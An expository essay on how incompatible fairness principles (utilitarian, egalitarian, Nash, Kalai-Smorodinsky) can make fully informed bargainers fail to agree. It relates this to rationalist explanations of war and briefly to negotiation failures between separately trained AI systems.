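# Incompatible fairness norms as a cause of bargaining breakdown

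## How two reasonable ideas of a fair division can conflict

Two sides can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to no deal. The usual explanations are that one side is hiding something, that nobody can enforce the promises, or that the thing in dispute cannot be divided. Another possible explanation is that the sides disagree about what is fair. Even if each side knows what every deal is worth to the other and could hold the other to its word, they may use different rules for sharing the gain, and neither will accept the share the other's rule gives it.

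Suppose two firms are negotiating a joint venture. One would invest 70 and the other 30, and the venture would return their money plus a gain of 100. The larger investor wants 70 of the gain because it supplies 70 percent of the money. The smaller investor wants 50 because neither firm can earn the gain without the other. Both arguments are familiar, and a person could hold either in good faith, but together the firms are asking for 120 percent of the gain. If both hold out, the deal fails and each firm loses what the other's proposal would have given it, which is 50 for the larger investor and 30 for the smaller.

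### Agreements, disagreement and division principles

The modern theory starts with *The Bargaining Problem*, in which the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that each fully knows the other's tastes and preferences, so the model has no private information.

A bargaining problem is a situation in which several agreements would benefit both sides, but the sides rank those agreements differently. Mathematically, it consists of a set $S$ of payoff pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ and a disagreement point $d = (d_1, d_2)$. Each pair in $S$ gives the value of an available agreement to side 1 and to side 2, and $d$ gives what each side gets without an agreement. For the joint venture, counting only gains, $S$ holds every pair that adds up to 100 or less, and $d$ is $(0, 0)$. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical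 Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs the consent of both sides, while either side can bring about $d$ alone by saying no.

The set $S$ normally includes lotteries. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected payoff halfway between their payoffs from the two outings. Nash already allowed a fair bargain to be a random method of deciding who gains.

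An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no other available agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the joint venture, every split that uses up the whole 100 is Pareto-optimal, including 70/30 and 50/50. Two firms that both insist on Pareto optimality would therefore avoid waste but could still disagree about how to divide the 100.

Choosing one of many Pareto-optimal agreements requires a division principle, or fairness norm, which is a rule that picks one agreement as the fair one. Economists often write such a rule as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both sides together. Kıbrıs distinguishes between reading this function as a prediction of where rational bargainers will end up, which is how Nash meant his, and reading it as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. On Nash's reading, the two sides can't disagree about the settlement,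 because he supposed that two rational people would expect the same one. If the function is advice, each side may follow different advice. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use the term normative disagreement for agents that follow incompatible welfare functions. They are concerned with AI systems that different owners train separately and then send to negotiate with each other.

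### Four principles and the case for each

Four principles dominate the formal literature. Nash proposed one of them in 1950, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed another. Each principle picks the agreement with the highest score on its formula:

| Principle | Score |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| Egalitarian | $\min\{x_1 - d_1,\; x_2 - d_2\}$ |
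| Nash | $(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $\min\left\{\dfrac{x_1 - d_1}{a_1 - d_1},\; \dfrac{x_2 - d_2}{a_2 - d_2}\right\}$ |

In the last row, $a_1$ is the most side 1 could get from any agreement that leaves side 2 no worse off than disagreement would, and $a_2$ is the corresponding maximum for side 2.

The argument for the utilitarian principle is that it selects the agreement with the greatest total benefit. But its formula does not include the disagreement payoffs $d$, so the agreement it selects can leave one side worse off than no deal. The usual fix is to consider only agreements that both sides prefer to no deal.

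The case for the egalitarian principle is that both sides are equally necessary to the deal and so should gain equally from it. Under this principle, neither side ends up with less when more agreements become available, a property Ehud Kalai used in 1977 to single it out.

Nash's product looks arbitrary by comparison, and the argument for it is indirect. He wrote down conditions (axioms) that a solution ought to meet and proved that only the product rule meets them all:

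- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
- The choice does not depend on the units in which anyone measures a side's payoffs.
- If the sides would settle on some agreement, and other agreements then drop out of the set, they still settle on it.

To prove this, we can rescale the payoffs so that $d$ is $(0,0)$ and the agreement with the largest product is $(1,1)$. Every available agreement must then satisfy $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$, because mixing $(1,1)$ with any agreement beyond that line would yield a lottery with a product above 1. We can therefore enclose $S$ in a larger symmetric set with that line as its edge. Symmetry and Pareto-optimality force the choice of $(1,1)$ in the larger set. By the last condition, $(1,1)$ must then also be the choice in $S$.

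That last condition, which Kıbrıs calls contraction independence, is the contested one. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Nash himself voiced misgivings about it in 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing some agreements may tilt the remaining ones towards one side, which would seem to be a reason to move the choice that way. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with the condition that side 1 should not end up with less when new agreements become available and side 2's best possible payoff stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this. The only rule that satisfies it along with Nash's other three conditions gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is the rule's intuitive appeal.

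In a tariff negotiation from Kıbrıs's survey, different bargaining rules give different tariffs. The European Union and a candidate country must agree on a tariff rate $t$ between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is $1 - t$, the candidate's is $\sqrt{t}$, and both get zero if talks fail. The Nash rule gives a tariff of one third, and the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give 0.38. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of payoffs, gives one quarter. Two negotiators could agree on all the payoffs and still disagree about the tariff because they favor different rules.

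### One small game, four answers

Stastny and colleagues use an even simpler case, on which they later ran experiments with trained agents. It is a version of a textbook game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Each player chooses B or S without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs, player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
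|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Matching on B and matching on S are both Pareto-optimal, and both are equilibria: once the players are there, neither gains by switching alone. Players who can watch the same coin have further options. A lottery that sends both of them to B with probability $p$ and both to S otherwise is worth $2 + 2p$ to player 1 and $2 - p$ to player 2. The scores of three candidates, with the disagreement point at $(0,0)$, are:

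| Principle | Both B: (4, 1) | Both S: (2, 2) | Even lottery: (3, 1.5) | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Both B |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Both S |
| Nash | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Even lottery |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Even lottery |

Allowing other lotteries does not change these picks. The Nash product is $(2 + 2p)(2 - p) = 4 + 2p - 2p^2$, which peaks at the even lottery, $p = 1/2$. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the highest possible payoffs are 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, and the even lottery gives each player three quarters of their maximum.

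The two players rank the principles in opposite order. Player 1 gets 4 under the utilitarian rule, 3 under Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, and 2 under the egalitarian rule, while player 2 gets 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. Arguing over principles instead of outcomes therefore reproduces the original bargaining problem.

Kıbrıs describes a game, due to van Damme in 1986, in which each player declares a division rule instead of a demand. If the two rules call for incompatible payoffs, the players strike out every agreement that gives someone more than his own rule assigned him, apply both rules to what is left, and repeat. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to declare the Nash rule, which seems to resolve the conflict. But the players in this game have already accepted the procedure for striking out agreements, and they pick their rules as tactics, so the result does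 not apply to someone who holds the egalitarian rule because he thinks it is right.

Part of the conflict in the small game comes from how the payoffs are interpreted. Nash treated the units of each person's payoffs as arbitrary, so halving all of player 1's payoffs should not change the problem. The two matches are then worth $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still pick the even lottery between them, and the egalitarian rule, which picked S before, now picks it too. The utilitarian rule no longer favors any outcome, since every lottery between the two matches adds up to 3. The conflict between $(4,1)$ and $(2,2)$ therefore exists only for people who think that a unit to player 1 can be compared with a unit to player 2. Many people will accept that comparison when payoffs are sums of money. They must still choose between the larger total and the equal shares, and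 they may also be bargaining with someone who rejects the comparison.

### What symmetry settles

If the payoffs of the two matches are changed to $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, the players still prefer different matches, but the game is now symmetric, meaning that for any payoff pair they can reach, they can also reach the same pair with the numbers swapped. If they can both see the same fair coin, they can both play B on heads and S on tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a mismatch gives them both nothing.

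Every impartial principle that picks a single outcome must pick the coin toss. A principle is impartial if relabelling the players makes no difference. Swapping the labels in a symmetric game gives back the same game, so the principle must give back the same outcome, which is possible only if both players receive the same payoff. The coin toss is the only Pareto-optimal outcome with equal payoffs. Stastny and colleagues make the stronger claim that all impartial welfare functions recommend the toss. That claim needs a small qualification for the utilitarian rule, which ranks the toss equal to every other lottery between the two matches because the payoffs always add up to 5.

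Both players must see the same coin toss. Without a shared coin, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike is one where each randomises privately and chooses his own favourite three times in five. They then match only 48 percent of the time, and each expects 1.2 instead of 2.5. They lose the difference because they fail to coordinate, and they may not disagree about fairness at all.

The players can flip the same coin in the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, but this does not settle their disagreement. The even lottery has a lower expected total payoff than $(4,1)$ and is less equal than $(2,2)$, so both a utilitarian and an egalitarian can call it second best.

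Impartiality can still rule out some claims about what is fair when a game is asymmetric. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibria worth $(15, 10)$ and $(1, 11)$. Player 2 prefers the second, but an impartial principle scores $(1, 11)$ the same as its mirror image $(11, 1)$, and $(15, 10)$ is better than $(11, 1)$ for both players. Any impartial score that rises when both players gain must therefore rank $(15, 10)$ higher, so player 2 cannot defend $(1, 11)$ on grounds of fairness. The same test does not rank $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, because $(2, 2)$ is better for one player and worse for the other than both $(4, 1)$ and its mirror image $(1, 4)$. In this fairly exact sense, both sides in a normative disagreement can be reasonable.

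Symmetry removes the clash only between parties who already agree that nothing besides the payoffs should count, and the firms in the joint venture do not agree on this. Their set of payoffs is symmetric, because they can divide 100 in any way they like. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all give 50/50, and the utilitarian rule is indifferent. None of them can single out 70/30, because all four depend only on $S$ and $d$, which do not include the sums the firms invested. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this feature of the theory, which treats two negotiations with the same payoffs as the same problem, however else they differ. A modified Nash rule can express the larger investor's claim, since maximising $(x_1 - d_1)^{0.7}(x_2 - d_2)^{0.3}$ yields exactly 70/30. Kıbrıs presents such exponents as measures of bargaining power, but they can also be read as shares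 of the investment.

### The direction of the clash

Two firms with different principles do not always ask for too much. The joint venture has four possible combinations of claims:

| | Smaller investor claims half | Smaller investor claims a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger investor claims a proportional share | 70 + 50 = 120 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| Larger investor claims half | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 30 = 80 |

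The firms disagree about fairness in two of the four cells. When each holds the principle that favours itself, their demands are jointly infeasible, meaning that no available agreement can satisfy both. Talks then break down if both firms show insistence, which means refusing an agreement because it departs from one's own principle, even though it beats the disagreement point. Giving way also carries a risk, since a reputation for flexibility invites others to exploit it. When each firm holds the principle that favours the other, both demands can be met with 20 left over.

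The bargaining rules determine what happens to the spare 20. In a demand game, both sides name a payoff at the same time. If the demands are jointly feasible, each side receives what it named; otherwise, both receive their disagreement payoffs. Here the modest firms collect 50 and 30 and leave 20 unclaimed, which is wasteful but far better than getting nothing. Firms that could keep talking would presumably divide the remainder.

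In the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, the players get nothing unless they make the same choice. If player 1 is a utilitarian and player 2 an egalitarian, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses S, and both get zero. They also get zero if each holds the principle that favours the other, because player 1, as an egalitarian, then chooses S and player 2, as a utilitarian, chooses B. In a demand game, this second pair would have asked for 2 and 1 and received them, although player 2 could have had one more unit without reducing player 1's share. Generosity therefore does not help when the players have to match, since any difference in principle that leads to different choices leaves both with zero. If their demands only have to fit within a total, the difference does the most damage when each player's principle favours that player.

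Some people in experiments demand a proportional share and others demand an equal one. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden that resembles the 70/30 case. Each of two players received four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players played a demand game for the money. When one player held three aces and the other held one, a proportional split was £7.50 and £2.50, and an equal split was £5 each. Among players with one ace, 48 percent demanded £5 and 33 percent demanded £2.50. Among players with three aces, 52 percent demanded £5, 24 percent demanded £6 and only 12 percent demanded £7.50.

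If these players were paired at random, in about 17 percent of pairs one player would demand £6 or £7.50 and the other £5, and the money would be lost. In about another 17 percent, one would demand £5 and the other £2.50, leaving a quarter of the money unclaimed. The experiment cannot show how many of these people were acting on a principle. A player who asked for £5 may have thought it fair or only guessed that the other player would ask for the same. Players also got their aces by luck, which makes the aces a weaker basis for a claim than money a firm has put at risk.

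## The standard explanations of costly conflict and what they leave open

In the joint venture, each firm would have done better to accept the other's terms than to lose the deal. Political scientists have studied the same kind of waste in war, which kills people and destroys property. When a war ends, the two sides have some division of whatever they were fighting over, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division at the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents such agreements.

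Fearon set aside two explanations for war, that leaders are sometimes irrational and that they sometimes profit from wars that hurt other people instead. He thought both were important in practice, but he wanted to know whether rational leaders who consider the costs of war could still end up fighting. He also found several popular explanations incomplete, including that states fight because no higher authority stops them and that each side expects to gain more from a war than it will lose. Neither of these explains why the two sides don't sign a settlement that is better still for both.

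### The settlements that beat war

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount $c_A$ and B an amount $c_B$, in the same units as the territory. A's expected payoff from war is then

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 0 - c_A = p - c_A,$$

and B's is $1 - p - c_B$. A peaceful border that gives A a share $x$ leaves B with $1 - x$. A prefers this border to war if $x > p - c_A$. B prefers it if $1 - x > 1 - p - c_B$, which is the same as $x < p + c_B$. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

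$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the amount that fighting would waste, unless one end of the territory cuts it short. The range exists whenever fighting would waste anything.

In his illustration, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each person, so every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 is better for both than fighting.

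In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) applies this to an existing border. If the border lies inside the range, neither side would fight to move it, and any proposed move makes one side worse off, so the border stays where it is. If it lies outside the range, one side would rather fight than accept it, while the other would rather give up territory than fight. They can't both prefer war to the existing border, because their payoffs from war add up to less than the whole territory. Even a state certain to lose has something to bargain with, since the winner would also suffer losses in a war and should be willing to give up a little to avoid them.

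The argument assumes that there is a true probability that A will win, even if the sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can draw the border anywhere. Peace should follow if these assumptions hold, the sides know the relevant facts and each can rely on the other to keep a deal. Fearon's explanations of war come from relaxing these conditions.

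### Private information

If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give $80 to both. Fearon argues that this mutual optimism is not a full explanation, because two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds. If they disagree, each must know something the other does not. They could pool what they know, agree on the odds and settle, so private information leads to war only if the sides also have a motive to misrepresent it.

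A numerical example shows where that motive comes from. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and its cost of fighting is 0.15, so its war payoff is 0.45. B's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.35, and only B knows which. A thinks the two are equally likely and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.95, B accepts only if its cost is high, and otherwise they fight. The larger demand is worth $(0.95 + 0.45)/2 = 0.70$ to A on average, which is more than 0.65, so A makes it, and war follows half the time.

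B would like to prevent this by announcing that its cost is low. But a B with a high cost would make the same announcement, since it would then keep 0.35 of the territory instead of 0.05. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves more generally that if talking is free and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says.

His main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." A state can make its warnings more convincing by backing them with actions such as mobilising troops, but these actions are convincing partly because they raise the risk of war.

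Private information is a less plausible explanation for long wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. If they go on fighting, something else must be preventing a settlement.

### Commitment problems

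A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to conflict but at least one can't bind itself to keep the deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight each other, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone, even though both fully know each other's preferences.

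States are in a similar position when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that fighting costs each side 0.15, and that A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A will be tempted to attack unless its peaceful share is at least 0.65, and B will be tempted unless A's share is at most 0.55, so no border removes both temptations. Because only one side can strike first, many borders would still be better for both than war, but none would last without an outside enforcer.

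Shifts in power can have the same effect. Suppose A is growing stronger, so that its chance of winning a war will soon rise by $\Delta$, and that war destroys a fraction $d$ of the territory's value. B could accept a generous offer today, but A will use its new strength to demand more tomorrow. A would promise restraint to prevent an attack now, but nobody could enforce the promise. Powell shows that if both sides care enough about the future, B attacks at once when $\Delta(1 - d) > d$. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, B attacks when it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

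The disputed land can itself shift bargaining power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that the Winter War, which both governments wanted to avoid, may have happened partly because Stalin could not credibly promise not to do so.

War can also break out because peace is too expensive. The bargaining range is derived on the assumption that peace is free, but if each side must pay for an army every year to deter the other, a war that removes the threat for good may be cheaper. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war." Slantchev lists this as a separate explanation, but it is a kind of commitment problem. In his model, both sides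 would be better off without the armies and keep them only because neither can trust the other to disarm, so an enforceable disarmament treaty would solve the problem.

### Indivisible stakes

The third explanation drops the assumption that the sides can draw the border anywhere. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.6, that fighting costs each side 0.15, and that one side must have all of the territory. War is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B. A side that gives way receives zero, so each would rather fight.

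Fearon grants that indivisible issues could logically cause war but doubts that this happens often. Rulers have bought and sold territory, as when France sold Louisiana to the United States, and Mafia families in Sicily have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Nobody proposed this because it would have broken too many conventions for anyone at home to accept, so the throne was indivisible for political rather than physical reasons.

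Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible territory is a lottery, since A wins the territory with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the sides drew lots at the same odds instead, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and each would avoid the 0.15 it loses by fighting. Both sides would therefore prefer this agreement to war, even though the territory cannot be divided.

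After the draw, the loser has nothing, but a war would still be worth 0.45 to A or 0.25 to B, so whichever side loses has every reason to ignore the result and fight. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He concludes that there are two rationalist explanations of war rather than three.

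### A removal test

If private information, commitment problems and indivisibility are the only obstacles to a settlement between rational parties, then removing all of them should bring peace. This suggests a test for any particular conflict. We can imagine that both sides know every fact about strength, costs and determination, and that an authority can enforce any deal between them, including promises about the future and the results of lotteries. They can also draw lots and pay each other compensation. If they would then settle, at least one of the three obstacles was necessary for the conflict; otherwise, the conflict must have some other cause.

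The historical cases show how the test works. With full disclosure, Germany's leaders would have known in July 1914 what Russia and Britain were going to do. With an enforceable guarantee, the Finns could have given up the islands without fearing the next demand. The rival backers of the Spanish candidates could have drawn lots or paid for the throne. These are guesses, and real conflicts usually involve several obstacles. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing power also made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914. An experimenter has an advantage over a historian because she can set up a bargaining problem without any of these obstacles.

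It is important to remove all the obstacles, not only private information. Powell describes a pure commitment problem as one in which states have complete information and still fight. By that description, two fully informed sides who fight because they disagree about fairness have a commitment problem, even if each trusts the other completely. Making deals enforceable shows whether they failed to agree because they could not make binding promises.

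### Choosing one settlement from the range

Fearon proves that settlements better than war exist, but not that the two sides will choose the same one. In his simplest model they don't have to choose, because A makes a single demand that B can only accept or resist by force. With full information, A demands the most that B will tolerate, which is $p + c_B$, and gets it, so the order of moves determines the division. When neither side has the sole right to make a demand, the model no longer implies a single border. Slantchev acknowledges that we can't say exactly where a revised border would be, only that it would lie in the bargaining range.

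Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that fighting would cost each side 0.15. The bargaining range runs from $0.6 - 0.15 = 0.45$ to $0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75$. A currently holds only 0.3 of the territory, so it would rather fight than leave the border alone. A insists on 0.6, because it believes that a fair division follows each side's chance of winning. B insists on 0.5, because it believes that a fair division is an equal one. The demands add up to 1.1, so they are jointly infeasible. The possible outcomes are:

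| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Division by odds of winning | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Equal division | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| War | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A would gain 0.05 by accepting B's terms instead of fighting, and B would gain 0.15 by accepting A's. Both sides know this, and they also know the odds, the costs of fighting and each other's principles. They can divide the territory at any point, and suppose a court would enforce any agreement they signed. None of the standard obstacles remains. If each side refuses to depart from its own principle, they still fight and waste a combined 0.30. The court does not help because they have signed no agreement.

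Formal bargaining theory does not settle the dispute, because its answer depends on where the two sides start. With war as the disagreement point, A starts from 0.45 and B from 0.25, and peace saves 0.30. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all split this saving equally, which gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. B can object that A gets more only because A is better at war, which B denies is a good reason for a larger share. If both sides start from zero instead, the same three rules give each side half. Both sides can therefore appeal to symmetry, but they disagree about where a fair division should start.

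A's principle gives the same answer as the three rules here only because the two sides have equal costs. If fighting cost A 0.20 and B 0.10, the range would run from 0.40 to 0.70, and the rules would give its midpoint, 0.55. Three plausible answers, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, would then all be better than war for both sides.

A higher cost of fighting gives both sides more reason to settle, but it also widens the range of divisions they both prefer to war, so more fairness principles can fall within it. If war cost each side only 0.01, the range would run from 0.59 to 0.61. Equal division would fall outside it, and A would refuse 0.5 because it expected more from war. So two conflicting principles can both be acceptable to both sides only when fighting is costly enough for the range to include the divisions they recommend.

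The two principles in the example imply the same division when the sides are equally strong, and increasingly different divisions as one side becomes stronger. If people hold such principles, they should find it harder to agree when their strengths are unequal. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found this pattern in a laboratory experiment, but only when the players chose their own demands. Conflict was then more likely the more unequal their fighting strengths were. When the players could only accept or reject a division that someone else proposed, inequality made no difference. A clash of principles would explain both results, since players who receive an outside proposal don't have to come up with the same division themselves. Strategic uncertainty, the explanation that Herbst and colleagues give, would also explain both. Players who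 set their own demands have to guess what the other will ask for, and the guess may be harder when one of them is stronger.

### Why a lottery does not settle it

A lottery solves the problem of indivisibility by creating compromises where none existed, but A and B can already choose any compromise between their terms. If they draw lots and A's terms win with probability $q$, with B's terms winning otherwise, A's expected share is $0.5 + 0.1q$. Each value of $q$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to a border they could have drawn, so choosing $q$ means choosing a division. An even chance gives A an expected 0.55, which A thinks is 0.05 too little and B thinks is 0.05 too much.

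The same difficulty affects Powell's lottery for an indivisible territory. He gives A a 0.6 chance of winning the lottery because that is its chance of winning the war. This is enough for his purpose, since he needs only one lottery that both sides prefer to fighting. But both sides would also prefer any other chance between 0.45 and 0.75 to war. A will say that the lottery should match its chance of winning the war, and B will ask for a fair coin toss. If A instead takes the whole territory and pays B for its share, they must still decide whether the price is 0.4 or 0.5.

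Some people who can't agree on an outcome will agree to toss a coin. If A and B both regard an even chance between their proposals as a fair way to end the argument, they can avoid the war, and each will do better than by fighting. But then they share a principle about fair procedures. The removal test supplies a coin and a court to enforce the result, but not this shared principle.

### Coordination and insistence

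The standard literature comes closest to this problem when it discusses coordination, in which the parties must arrive at the same one of several possible outcomes. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that fully informed states can fight in equilibrium even though peace is also an equilibrium and better agreements exist. The same can happen in a simple demand game. If A demands 0.8 of the territory and B demands 0.6, A could avoid war only by coming down to 0.4, and B only by coming down to 0.2. Neither gives way, because each would get less than war is worth to it.

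Fearon and Powell are skeptical of explanations of this kind. Powell thinks that pointing to an equilibrium that is worse for both sides than another is a weak answer to the puzzle, unless there is also a convincing theory of why they would end up there. Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. But he was discussing a situation in which both states most prefer that neither attacks, and each needs only to be sure that the other won't. A conversation could give them that assurance. A and B prefer different settlements, so they would disagree when they discussed which one to choose.

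Powell's demand for a theory is harder to answer. When A asks for 0.6 and B for 0.5, the war that follows is not an equilibrium. If B will not move, A gains 0.05 by giving in, and if A will not move, B gains 0.15. The war happens only if both insist at the same time, and a state that cared only about the payoffs in the table would give in once it knew that the other side would insist.

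## Why neither side gives way

A side that rejects terms better than no deal must doubt that the other side will hold out, care about something besides its payoff, or be thinking about more than this one deal. These three explanations of insistence are based on expectations, preferences and policies respectively, and each implies a different way to bring the two sides to an agreement.

### Expecting the other side to agree

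People who think a division is obviously fair may expect any reasonable partner to agree. They then use their principle of fairness both to decide what to demand and to predict what the other side will accept. Birkeland (2011) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Behavioural Game Theory*, that norms of fairness can be focal points, which are outcomes that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to aim for them. A single focal point helps two sides coordinate, but if different principles make different outcomes stand out, each side can aim for its own and expect the other to aim for it too.

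This can happen even if neither side is very confident. In the small game from the first section, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 puts on player 2 choosing B. Choosing B is then worth $4p$ to player 1 and choosing S is worth $2(1-p)$, so B is better if

$$4p > 2(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

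Let $q$ be the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 choosing S. Player 2 expects $2q$ from choosing S and $1-q$ from choosing B, so S is better if $q > 1/3$.

Suppose each player knows nothing about the other and thinks the other is equally likely to choose B or S. Player 1 expects 2 from choosing B and 1 from choosing S. Player 2 expects 1 from S and 0.5 from B. Player 1 therefore chooses B, player 2 chooses S, and they are certain to get nothing, although each thought there was an even chance of a match. Being more pessimistic doesn't necessarily help, because insisting is still the better choice for both if each sees only a 40 percent chance that the other will go along.

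The players insist so readily in this matching game because giving way isn't safe. If both concede, they still fail to match. In the joint venture, a modest demand is safe. The larger investor can ask for 50 and get it whether the smaller investor asks for 30 or 50. It gets 70 only if the smaller investor asks for 30, so it should ask for 70 only if it is more than about 71 percent (50/70) sure that will happen. The smaller investor should ask for 50 rather than 30 only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the larger one will ask for 50. If both firms think the chances are even, they ask for 50 and 30 and leave 20 unclaimed. The joint venture therefore breaks down only if both firms are fairly confident and wrong, whereas the matching game can break down simply because neither player knows what the other will do.

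The confidence a side needs to hold out also depends on what it would lose if bargaining failed. In the territorial dispute, A can hold out for 0.6 or settle for 0.5, and war gives it 0.45. Holding out risks 0.05 to gain 0.10, which is worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B will give way is more than one in three. B can hold out for 0.5 or settle for 0.4, but war gives it only 0.25. It risks 0.15 to gain 0.10, so it needs to be more than 60 percent sure that A will give way. If only expectations mattered, the side that would lose more from a breakdown would usually concede.

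Even accurate expectations don't guarantee a match. Besides the two equilibria in which the players match for certain, the small game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises. Player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses S with probability 2/3, so each faces exactly the one-third chance that makes the two options equally good. They match on B with probability $2/3 \times 1/3 = 2/9$ and on S with the same probability, so they match 4/9 of the time. Their expected payoffs are

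$$\tfrac{2}{9}(4 + 2) = \tfrac{4}{3} \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{2}{9}(1 + 2) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

In this equilibrium, both players predict each other correctly, but each gets less than he would from the match he likes less (a payoff of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2). The probabilities depend only on the payoffs, so an experimenter who saw the players fail to match 5/9 of the time could not conclude from this alone that their principles had clashed.

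In this account, principles matter only as clues to what the other side will do. An egalitarian in player 1's position who expected most partners to choose B would choose B too. Better information should therefore change people's behaviour. If player 2 has visibly chosen S and cannot take it back, player 1 gains nothing by choosing B. Torges makes this point in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* about games in which one player moves first. If you know your friend is already at the Bach concert, you go there too.

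Torges is less optimistic about games that the same players repeat. They learn what the other tends to do, but each may also give up a match now in the hope of a better one later. Suppose that $n$ rounds remain. Player 1 can switch to S now and get 2 in every round. Or it can hold out for one more round and get nothing in that round. Player 2 will then give way with probability $r$, which would be worth 4 a round to player 1 from then on. If player 2 doesn't, player 1 settles for 2 a round. Holding out is better if

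$$(n-1)\bigl(4r + 2(1-r)\bigr) > 2n, \quad \text{which means} \quad r > \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Player 2's payoffs lead to the same condition. With 11 rounds left, each player should hold out if it thinks the chance that the other is about to give way is above 10 percent. They can therefore keep failing to agree even after each has seen exactly what the other wants, because neither knows how long the other will hold out.

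Expectations are a natural explanation for failures between AI systems from different developers. As Torges observes, a system that fails to reach agreements during training usually earns lower rewards, so it learns to do well with partners like those it trains with. If it learns to expect them to choose B, that expectation is correct in training but may be wrong about a system from another developer, and nothing in its training would have shown this.

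But a mistaken expectation cannot explain why someone refuses a final offer, because they know what the offer is and that refusing it means getting nothing.

### Preferring no deal to an unfair one

Some people would rather have nothing than accept what they regard as an unfair share. In a passage that Birkeland quotes, the social theorist Jon Elster wrote in 1989 that bargainers who disagree about norms argue in terms of their honour, and that honour can move people to harm themselves. Elster thought they could still compromise if they would "pour some water in their wine and let self-interest override honour."

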